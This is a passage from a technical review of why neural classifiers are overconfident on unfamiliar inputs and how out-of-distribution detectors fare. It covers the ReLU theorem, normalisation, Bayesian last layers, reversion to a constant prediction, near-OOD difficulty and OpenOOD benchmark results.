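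Confidence on plain noise depends heavily on how researchers set up the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence above 80% on noise, compared with 46.3% for Hein and colleagues' network. The two studies used different networks and noise, and Hein and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that they say already reduces overconfidence.

### Bounded inputs and normalised features

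The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not explain why a CIFAR-10 network gives an image of an apple a high confidence score. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that the argument also does not apply directly to words or other categories, which can't be scaled up. It is more relevant to measurements. A laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large, and the file format may not prevent this. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose controller receives brighter camera images than any in its training data and responds with extreme voltages.

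The design of the network can also break the argument. Transformers commonly apply layer normalisation just before the output layer. This operation takes the n features h₁ to hₙ of one input, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

gⱼ = (hⱼ − μ) / σ.

By the definition of the standard deviation, the squares of the new features add up to n. Their length as a vector is therefore √n for every input, however large the original features were. If the output layer has weights wₖ and constants bₖ, the difference between two logits is (wₖ − wₗ)·g + (bₖ − bₗ). A product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so this difference is at most

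√n · ‖wₖ − wₗ‖ + |bₖ − bₗ|.

The right-hand side does not depend on the input. If D is its largest value over all pairs of the K classes, the top probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + (K − 1)exp(−D)), which is below 1. Most versions of layer normalisation also multiply each feature by a learned constant, which changes D but leaves it finite.

That ceiling is usually far too high to prevent overconfidence. With 768 features, √n is 27.7. If the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length only 1 and the constants are equal, a two-class network can give one class a probability below one in a trillion. The ceiling has to be high for the network to be confident on familiar inputs, and an unfamiliar input whose normalised features point in the same direction gets the same output.

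Normalisation stops confidence from rising along a ray, but doesn't make it fall. In the earlier example, which had no normalisation, the features x and 2x serve as the logits. Their mean is 1.5x and their standard deviation is 0.5x, so normalising them gives −1 and 1 for every positive x. The confidence is then 88.1% at x = 1, at x = 10 and at x = 1,000,000. If the output layer multiplies both normalised features by 3, the confidence is 99.8% at all of those points.

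The type and position of normalisation matter. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, observe that batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, gives no such bound. At test time it subtracts one fixed number from each feature and divides by another, both computed during training, so a feature that is a thousand times larger before normalisation is still about a thousand times larger after it. A skip connection that carries unnormalised features around a layer normalisation also lets them grow again, unless another layer normalisation follows.

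Ziomek and colleagues proved a broader result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks that learn to predict a number. After training to convergence, one layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output bounded over all inputs. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, because they also showed that some weights that fit the training data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere, even with normalisation. In a test on real data, they trained small networks on proteins below a certain surface area and tested them on larger ones. The predictions for the larger proteins explained 50% of the variation with normalisation and 31% without, although the networks did about equally well on small proteins. They caution that a bounded prediction may still be wrong.

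### Making confidence fall with distance

A classifier can have the opposite behaviour by design. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes the logit of class k by comparing the input x with each training example xₗ:

fₖ(x) = the sum over l of cₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Each training example contributes a bump of influence that fades with distance, at a rate set by γ. Far from all of them every logit is close to 0, so softmax spreads the probability evenly. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and add up the differences between two classes' weights c over all examples, ignoring signs. If A is the largest such total for any pair of classes, no two logits can differ by more than A·exp(−γr²). It follows that if

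r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

every class has a probability within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.64. Beyond it, each class gets between 9% and 11%.

RBF networks show that a classifier need not be nearly certain far from its training data. But they rely on distances between inputs, and the distance between two lists of pixel values is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar bound on confidence far from the data for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

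One way to keep an accurate network is to let a second one overrule it. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, trained a separate network to estimate the probability q that an input is ID. Their combined classifier gives each class

q · (the classifier's probability) + (1 − q)/K.

If the classifier gives one of ten classes a probability of 99.9% but q is 1%, the combined confidence is 10.9%. To make q fall far from the data, Meinke and colleagues forced all the weights in the second network's last layer to be negative. The features entering that layer come out of ReLUs and can't be negative, so as they grow, the score for "ID" can only fall. The classifier can have any design and loses little accuracy, but the second network needs example outliers for training. It also tends to give low values of q, which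 can weaken detection of ordinary OOD images, so the researchers added a constant to its score to raise q. An earlier method used Gaussian mixture density models for the same purpose, but Meinke and colleagues judged these too weak to give guarantees close to the data on complex images.

Rashid and colleagues instead added one class to the network and made its logit grow faster than the others. Ordinary logits are weighted sums of the last hidden features, while the new logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with only positive weights. In the one-dimensional example, let the extra logit be 0.1x² − 3. At x = 10 the logits are 10, 20 and 7, and the network still gives its second class a probability of 99.995%. The extra logit becomes the largest at about x = 21. At x = 30 the logits are 30, 60 and 87, and the extra class has nearly all the probability. The extra logit is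 guaranteed to become the largest eventually, but training determines where this happens.

PreLoad also needs outliers for training, and used 300,000 miscellaneous images. One test used noise images multiplied by 10,000. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of the scaled noise on all five datasets, and PreLoad accepted none. Networks with an extra class that had an ordinary logit were unreliable, accepting an average of 20% on CIFAR-10 over five runs, with an error margin as large as the average.

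On unscaled OOD images, the squared logit made little difference. For CIFAR-10, a standard network accepted 51.1% of these images, compared with 6.0% for PreLoad and 5.7% for a network with an ordinary extra class. Most of the gain on realistic images therefore came from the added class and its training outliers, and the squared logit mattered mainly far from the training data.

### Uncertain weights

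Standard training produces a single value for each weight. A Bayesian network keeps a range of plausible values and averages the predictions they lead to. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to do this in the last layer. They describe that layer's weights by a normal distribution, so the lead of one logit over the other has a mean m and a variance v. The averaged confidence is then approximately

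1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

Along a ray, the mean lead and its standard deviation, the square root of v, both grow in proportion to distance. The standard deviation grows because an error in a weight changes the lead more when the weight multiplies a larger feature. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation therefore approaches a constant, and so does the confidence.

In the example with logits x and 2x, the lead is x, so its weight is 1. If that weight has a variance of 1, the confidence is 70% at x = 1, 82% at x = 5 and 83% at x = 10, and it never exceeds 83.2%. A smaller variance gives less protection. If the variance is 0.01, the limit is above 99.9999%, so the network can still be nearly certain far from its training data.

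Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig obtained the normal distribution with a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and takes its width from the curvature of the training loss. The network needs no retraining, and in the two-class approximation its predicted classes don't change. An engineer must choose a setting that controls the width. A wide distribution lowers confidence on familiar data as well as far from it, so the researchers used familiar images and noise to choose a setting that balanced these effects.

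On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the standard network's average confidence on noise multiplied by 100 was 98.9%. The Bayesian last layer reduced this to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and experiments with more classes had mixed results. On the full CIFAR-10, with noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer reduced confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% and raised the AUROC from 10.9% to 100%. On MNIST, it reduced confidence only from 100.0% to 99.9%, and the AUROC was just 9.6%. Treating the weights in every layer as uncertain reduced confidence on MNIST to 55.6%, but this version took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the standard network.

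The last-layer method helped only modestly at ordinary distances from the training data. It raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers to 96.4%, up from 95.8%, and lowered average confidence on CIFAR-10's own test images from 97.1% to 92.8%.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addressed the remaining overconfidence by adding a random function to the logits, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features. The function has a mean of zero, and its variance is almost zero near the training data but grows with the cube of the distance from it. The standard deviation therefore grows as distance to the power 1.5, faster than the mean lead, so z approaches zero and the classes approach equal probability. The decline is gradual because z is inversely proportional to the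 square root of distance, so going 100 times further out divides it by only 10.

### Simpler networks

Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Simplification Is All You Need against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, blame overconfidence on excessive complexity. They train a smaller network to imitate a larger one, for example a ResNet-18 to imitate a ResNet-50, and gradually remove some of the smaller network's ReLUs during training. To remove a ReLU, they replace it with a leaky one and raise its slope for negative numbers from 0 to 1, at which point it passes every number through unchanged. They report that both steps reduce overconfidence on OOD images and that the combination beats earlier remedies.

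Simplification cannot avoid the theorem's conclusion. A network with no ReLUs is affine everywhere, so it has a single region, and almost every ray through it still leads to certainty. If simplification helps, it must change confidence at ordinary distances, which the theorem does not cover. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) also look for the cause at these distances in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. They use optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching one distribution to another as efficiently as possible, to locate inputs with ambiguous meaning, and argue that classifiers are especially prone to overconfidence on them.

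## Why does confidence often fall as inputs become less familiar?

The ReLU theorem does not cover photographs, because their pixel values can't grow without limit. The networks of Hein and colleagues were, on average, less confident on images from other datasets than on their own test images. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) claims more broadly that as high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach the single answer that would minimize its average training loss if it received no input.

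### The best constant guess

Kang and colleagues call this answer the optimal constant solution. Given training labels y₁ to yₙ and a loss function L, it is the constant c that minimises

(L(c, y₁) + … + L(c, yₙ)) / n.

Suppose the training set has 60 photographs of cats, 30 of dogs and 10 of trucks. The usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. If a model must make the same prediction for every photograph, it minimizes this loss by predicting 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% truck, which are the label frequencies. Its average loss is then 0.90, compared with 1.10 if it gives each class a third.

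The best constant prediction depends on the loss. If a network predicts people's ages and is trained on squared error, the best constant is the average age, which is 40 for a training set with ages 20, 30 and 70. A network can also output both a mean and a standard deviation, and be trained to make the true age as probable as possible. The best constant is then a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of 21.6, which is a very vague prediction.

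CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so the best constant prediction gives each class 10%, and a network that drifts towards it loses confidence. Confidence need not fall when one class dominates. If 99% of a hospital's training scans show no tumour, the best constant prediction is 99% "no tumour", and a network that reverts to it on an unfamiliar scan will be almost certain that the patient has no tumour.

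### Measuring the drift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, including artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, clip art of household objects, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in another country. They used convolutional networks for images. For text, they trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, on Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews by other users. The losses were −log p for classification, squared error for predicting the rewards of different actions, and the mean-and-deviation loss for predicting numbers.

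To measure each shift, they trained a separate, simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The "OOD score" was the average probability this classifier gave to the correct source on test inputs. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured how far the main network's predictions were from the best constant prediction. For probabilities they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and for rewards they used squared error.

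Predictions were generally closer to the constant on test sets with higher OOD scores. The trend appeared with all three losses, in images and text, and in both kinds of network. In tests on digits and CIFAR-10 with the mean-and-deviation loss, the predicted spread increased as the images became more distorted, so the trend isn't simply a result of outputs getting smaller.

The evidence has some gaps. The correct labels in these experiments all came from the training task, so the experiments tested covariate shift and not objects from unknown classes. The text result is weaker than the others because Kang and colleagues exaggerated the shift by keeping only reviews that the network had misclassified, and classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes anyway. The OOD score measures how easily a classifier can tell a test set from the training data, which is not quite the same as unfamiliarity.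 A test set containing only one common kind of training image would score highly even though its images are familiar. Finally, the trend is in averages over whole test sets, which can hide a minority of confident predictions.

### How the signal fades

The weights in each layer of a network form a matrix. In a trained network, the features of familiar inputs and the rows of these matrices tend to lie along the same few directions. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, which the matrices largely filter out. If each layer passes on only 60% as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, three layers together pass on about 22% as much.

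Kang and colleagues tested a small network on rotated digits and a ResNet-20 on noisy CIFAR-10 images. As rotation or noise increased, less of the features in the later layers lay in the main directions of the weight matrix, and the product of matrix and features became smaller. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

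As the signal from the input weakens, the biases account for more of the output. To isolate their effect, Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero and computed the network's prediction, which was close to the best constant guess.

In the example with cats, dogs and trucks, let the biases in the last layer be the logarithms of the label frequencies, and let a clear photograph of a dog add 8 to the dog logit. The prediction changes as follows when the signal weakens:

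| Added to the dog logit | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20.6% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 41.4% | 8.4% |
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Confidence falls from 99.9% to about 50%, then rises to 60% as the answer switches to the commonest class.

The theory behind this mechanism covers the simpler case of a two-class ReLU network with no biases, inputs of length at most 1, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier proofs had shown that deep, wide networks of this kind tend to learn weight matrices of nearly rank one, so each matrix responds mainly to one direction. Kang and colleagues proved that a network which fits its training data with a clear margin must have large features on familiar inputs at every layer. For OOD inputs, they proved that if the features at any one layer have an average component of at most ε along that layer's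 direction, the average output size is at most a constant times the sum of ε and a remainder. The remainder arises because the matrices are only approximately rank one.

The theoretical bound is weaker than the experimental results. The published bound has a remainder that does not vanish as the network gets deeper, although an intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound whose remainder does. The theorem also assumes that OOD features do not align with the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, reasoning that training never optimises the network for such inputs.

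A further result concerns a network with one bias term, added to the output. Training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the best constant output only if those examples have about the same proportion of each class as the whole training set.

### Strength and direction in the last layer

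Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had reached a similar explanation by studying the last hidden layer. They regard a deep network as a filter that keeps the features that distinguish its classes and discards the rest. An OOD input seldom contains many of these features, so its feature vector z tends to be short. The features it does contain are rarely in a familiar combination, so z also tends to point away from the weight vectors of all the classes.

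Their simplified formula for the top probability among K classes is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−s · (1/(K − 1) + c))),

where s is the length of z and c is the cosine of the angle between z and the nearest class's weight vector. With ten classes, s = 10 and c = 0.9, the confidence is 99.96%. Halving s reduces it to 94.6%, and reducing c to 0.4 instead gives 94.9%. Together, the two changes bring it down to 58.9%. Moderate losses of strength and familiarity can therefore add up to a large loss of confidence.

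The formula assumes that the classes' weight vectors have equal lengths and are evenly spread, which Pearce and colleagues found to be roughly true of trained networks. To test whether this matters, they fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of a small network to recognise three digits. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy, but the network separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the last layer's weights were evenly spread or learned in training.

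They also checked what kinds of input the filter lets through. They trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits.

Studies disagree about how generally features shrink on OOD inputs. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the average, spread and maximum of the activations are higher for ID than for OOD images in most feature dimensions. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute that OOD images generally produce shorter feature vectors. They say that earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and that the pattern does not hold across the ImageNet networks they examined. Feature length also depends on properties that have little to do with familiarity. For example, images of a single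 colour often produce short feature vectors because they contain little to activate the network.

### Missing familiar features

Confidence may fall on less familiar inputs because the usual features are absent. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, detectors based on a classifier's outputs respond mainly to this absence, and hardly at all to the presence of new features.

Suppose a classifier recognises trucks by four features (wheels, headlights, windscreen and cargo bed), each of which adds 3 to the truck logit. A photograph of a truck scores 12. A tree has none of these features and scores 0, so a threshold on the largest logit easily rejects it. A tractor has wheels, headlights and a windscreen, so it scores 9. A person can tell from the plough behind it that it isn't a truck, but the network learned no feature for ploughs because classifying its training data didn't require one,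 so the plough adds nothing to any logit.

In the same example, a truck half hidden behind a wall may show only two of its features and score 6, so the detector ranks it as stranger than the tractor. If a photograph shows a truck beside an unknown machine, the truck alone brings the score to 12, and the detector misses the machine.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones. If the hypothesis is right, someone might also be able to deceive a detector by adding familiar features to an image of something new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats maximum softmax probability (MSP) as one of several familiarity scores that such attacks might target.

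In the extreme case, an OOD input produces the same last-layer features as a familiar one, and no score computed from those features can separate the two. Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this overlap contributes to detection failures. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as OOD data. The entropy of the softmax output, a measure of how widely it spreads the probability, reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score based on how densely training examples filled the surrounding region of feature space reached 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to the way softmax assigns confidence, for example its high values beyond the training clusters, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to overlapping features.

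The estimate depends on the density score being nearly ideal. If a better score exists, overlap accounts for a smaller share. Still, the estimate suggests that on ordinary images, confusing new features with old ones matters at least as much as the runaway confidence in the ReLU theorem. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed almost no overlap, but their tests were easy, such as telling pets from satellite images.

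### How this fits with the ReLU theorem

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every feature and logit by t. An input's effect on the output therefore depends on both its size and how well its direction matches the weights. In a two-class network, a noise image that matches the weights poorly might produce logits that differ by only 0.5, which gives a confidence of 62%. Multiplying every pixel value by ten raises the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, although the image matches the weights no better.

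In the ReLU theorem, the input can grow until its size outweighs any mismatch. The theorem of Kang and colleagues limits that size to 1 and varies the mismatch, so both results can hold for the same network. Pearce and colleagues add that diagrams with two input dimensions are misleading about image classifiers. With only two dimensions, the network has few features to extract, and the obvious way for an input to be unusual is to lie far out along a ray. A photograph has thousands of pixels with limited values, and it is usually unfamiliar because of how those pixels are arranged.

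Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, attribute the difference partly to the network's form. Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, and normalisation layers keep features bounded, while a network that predicts an unrestricted number from a few inputs has neither limit. But Kang and colleagues found the fading signal in networks without normalisation, and the drift towards the constant in networks that predicted unrestricted numbers, so neither limit is necessary for predictions to revert to the constant. Bounded image inputs and poor alignment seem to explain more of the difference.

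A bounded output can still be far from a cautious guess. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks to compute x² from values of x between −3 and 3. If those values are evenly spread, the best constant guess is 3. The output of a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, kept growing outside that range and reached about 1,100 at x = 200. The output of a network with sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side of the range and 23 on the other, far above both the best constant guess and the largest training value of 9.

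When a network reverts to the constant, the error can be hard to notice. Rocha and colleagues point out that a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion than an absurdly large one. If the network predicts only a number, with no measure of uncertainty, an estimated age of 40 for an unreadable face looks like any other estimate.

### Inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues found exceptions to their rule when they altered digit images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The separate classifier rated the altered images as more OOD than ordinary test digits, yet the network's predictions were farther from the best constant prediction and its features were larger in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that optimising an input can align its features more closely with the weights,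 the reverse of what usually happens to unfamiliar inputs. This is consistent with the nearly 100% confidence that Hein and colleagues obtained on optimised noise.

The other exception, which involved no attack, was a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the images were blurred, but away from it when they contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As the noise increased, the features grew and the estimated ages rose. Kang and colleagues are unsure why, but suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. A distortion can thus strengthen a familiar feature by accident, and its effect depends on which features the network learned to use for its task.

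Extreme input values are another source of large features, particularly in tables of measurements. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) proves that if scaling an input drives the softmax confidence to 100%, at least one feature in the last hidden layer must grow without limit. Confidence approaches 100% only if the gap between logits keeps growing. Since logits are fixed weighted sums of those features, the gap can't keep growing while all the features stay bounded.

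Unusually large features can therefore be a sign that an input is OOD. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set a limit slightly above nearly all activations from held-out ID data. For a new input, they square the amount by which each activation exceeds the limit, add the squares and take the square root. With a limit of 5, activations of 2, 9 and 14 have excesses of 0, 4 and 9, which gives a score of about 9.8. They multiply this score by a constant and add it to an existing detector's score, such as one based on MSP.

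On five tabular datasets, the addition improved the average AUROC of MSP on artificially scaled inputs by 45.6%. The improvement was 41.1% when the OOD inputs were real patient records from another medical database. The extra score is zero for an input whose features shrink, so it must be used alongside a confidence score.

### Choosing a loss so that the default is to abstain

If predictions revert to a constant that depends on the loss, an engineer can choose a loss whose constant leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task in which a system earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

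On CIFAR-10 each label is correct for one image in ten, so the best constant prediction for any label is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The best constant prediction for abstaining is 0. As the system's predictions approach the best constant for each option, it should abstain more often. An ordinary classifier in this experiment learned only which label was correct. Abstaining was never the correct label, so the classifier's best constant prediction gave abstaining no weight.

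Kang and colleagues compared the reward predictor with the classifier on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift increased, the reward predictor abstained more often and outscored the classifier by a growing margin, while the classifier almost never abstained. A third system, which served as an upper limit, abstained whenever a classifier's confidence was below the best threshold. Unlike the other two, it had been calibrated on the OOD images themselves. The reward predictor's rewards came fairly close to those of this third system.

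The experiment shows that the choice of loss can make a large difference, but not that this method is better than a simple confidence threshold. With these rewards, answering is better on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 80%. The natural baseline is therefore an ordinary classifier, calibrated on familiar data, that abstains when its confidence is below 80%, but the experiment did not include one. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available.

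The method also depends on the rewards and on how common each class is. Under the same scoring, always giving a label that is correct for a share p of the training data gets an average reward of 5p − 4, which is positive if p is above 80%. If 90% of a clinic's training scans are healthy, always answering "healthy" gets an average of 0.5, compared with 0 for abstaining. A system that reverted to its best constant answer on unfamiliar scans would call them all healthy. To make abstention the default in that clinic, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to exceed 9 points.

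## Why are unfamiliar inputs harder to detect when they resemble the training data?

Near-OOD inputs share many features with the training classes, so the tractor in the earlier example was harder for a truck classifier to reject than the tree.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* that such near-OOD inputs are also the more common kind in practice. A system that detects disease will often receive data from patients with unusual combinations of conditions, and less often from a completely broken sensor.

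### Measuring nearness

To put a number on nearness, Winkens and colleagues proposed the *confusion log probability* (CLP). It measures how often classifiers mistake OOD images for ID ones even after training on both. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they pool the two datasets and train five classifiers on all 110 classes. The classifiers then label OOD test images that they have not seen. Let cₖ(x) be the average probability that the five classifiers give to class k for image x. For a set D of OOD test images,

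CLP(D) = log( the average over x in D of the sum of cₖ(x) over the ID classes k ).

Suppose CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, and a classifier assigns three photographs of pickup trucks total probabilities of 60%, 30% and 9% across CIFAR-10's ten classes. The average is 33%, so the confusion log probability (CLP) is log 0.33, or −1.1. If photographs of oranges average 0.1%, their CLP is −6.9. A CLP closer to zero means that the out-of-distribution images are nearer to the in-distribution data.

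The CLP can describe a whole dataset or a single class. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the OOD classes in three common tests, the same values converted back to probabilities, and the AUROC of two detectors:

| Training data | OOD images | CLP | Probability given to ID classes | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
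| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% | 89.9% | 99.1% |

Both detectors did best on the house numbers, which are by far the least similar to the training data. The Mahalanobis detector improved much more than MSP did, though its developers had tuned it on labelled OOD images. The first row is harder to compare with the others because its classifier also had ten times as many classes.

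The first row is surprising because the photographs contain enough information to tell the datasets apart fairly reliably. After training on both datasets, the five classifiers gave CIFAR-100's classes at most 7.4% of the probability on any CIFAR-10 class. Yet detectors built on a network that had never seen CIFAR-10 put only about 77% of pairs in the right order. The difficulty must therefore come more from what that network learned than from the pictures.

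Computing the CLP requires labelled examples of the OOD classes, so engineers can use it to measure how difficult a benchmark is, but not to predict how hard uncollected inputs will be to detect.

### Features that training leaves out

Winkens and colleagues use points on a plane to illustrate how a classifier can discard a feature needed to detect OOD inputs. Two classes differ only in their horizontal position, and the OOD points can be distinguished from both only by considering vertical position. A network trained to separate the classes can ignore vertical position, and a detector that used its features reached an AUROC of 67%. When the network was also trained to distinguish individual points, the AUROC rose to 100%.

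The extra task is called contrastive training. For images, it makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give different photographs different features, even within the same class. Winkens and colleagues combined this with label smoothing, which discourages extreme logits and draws each class into a tighter cluster.

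For every network, they scored an image by how well its features fitted the distribution of some training class. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the two changes raised the AUROC from 63.9% to 78.3%. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 96.7% to 99.5%. Richer features helped most when the unfamiliar classes resembled the training classes, but the improved CIFAR-10 network still could not distinguish pickup trucks and buses from the automobiles and trucks in its training data.

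Ordinary training seems to produce the features needed for near-OOD detection partly by luck. Winkens and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starting points and ranked every OOD image against the ID test images on a scale of 0 to 100. For ordinary CIFAR-100 networks, the rank of a CIFAR-10 image typically varied by 23 points from run to run, so an image that ranked as unusual in one run could rank as fairly normal in another. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on images of house numbers, the rank typically varied by 7 points.

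However, more features do not always improve detection. *Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) reports that contrastive training creates several directions in which features vary widely, and that these directions can help or harm detection depending on which score is used.

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) plotted the overlap that results when features are missing. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-100 and compared its features for two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, with its features for automobiles, which are not a CIFAR-100 class. The three groups overlapped on a two-dimensional plot. Reducing many dimensions to two can itself create overlap, but the detector also gave the automobiles low Mahalanobis distances, which did not depend on the plot. Features can therefore overlap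 even for objects that look nothing alike to a person.

### Distance and the number of classes

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out how distance affects detection in a simplified setting. They assume that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around the class's centre, that all k clouds have the same shape and number of examples, and that OOD inputs form one more cloud of this shape. If an input lies at distances d₁ to dₖ from the class centres, measured in standard deviations, its score is

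exp(−d₁²/2) + … + exp(−dₖ²/2).

For data of this form, the score ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the true probability density of the training data, so a better estimate of that density could not improve the ranking.

Morteza and Li prove that the average score of in-distribution (ID) inputs exceeds that of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by at most half the sum of the distances from the OOD centre to the class centres. This gap must therefore shrink to zero as the OOD centre approaches all of the class centres. The bound does not force the gap to zero when an OOD class is close to only one training class, as pickup trucks are to trucks. If the training classes are far apart, though, the gap closes in that case too, because both averages then depend mainly on the distance to that one class.

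The number of classes matters as well. Let the OOD centre be at distance r from every class centre, and the class centres at distance √2·r from each other. If the scores are scaled so that an ID input gets an average of 1 from its own class, Morteza and Li's formula becomes

D = 1 − exp(−r²/4) − (k − 1)·(exp(−r²/4) − exp(−r²/2)).

The last term grows with k, so every added class reduces D. At a distance of 4, D is 0.96 with two classes, 0.82 with ten and −0.80 with a hundred. A negative D means that OOD inputs have the higher average score, because they are moderately close to every class and a hundred small contributions add up to more than a single large one. At a distance of 6, the effect almost disappears, and D is 0.99 even with a hundred classes.

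Morteza and Li also ran simulations, because a difference between averages does not determine how often a detector makes mistakes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector accepted fewer OOD inputs as the distance grew. It accepted more when the number of classes rose from 10 to 100, and also when the number of features rose from 100 to 1,000. The features of real networks may not form such regular clusters, but the results suggest that closeness to the training data and a large number of classes each make OOD inputs harder to detect.

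### Near and far in OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares detectors on the following test sets:

| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes or 200 of them | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (species), Textures, OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |

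SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that includes ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images that researchers selected by hand. Zhang and colleagues removed images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in that order, for detectors applied to ordinary classifiers trained without outliers. KNN measures an input's distance to the nearest training examples in feature space. ReAct and ASH alter the network's activations before computing a score.

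| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% / 89.7% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
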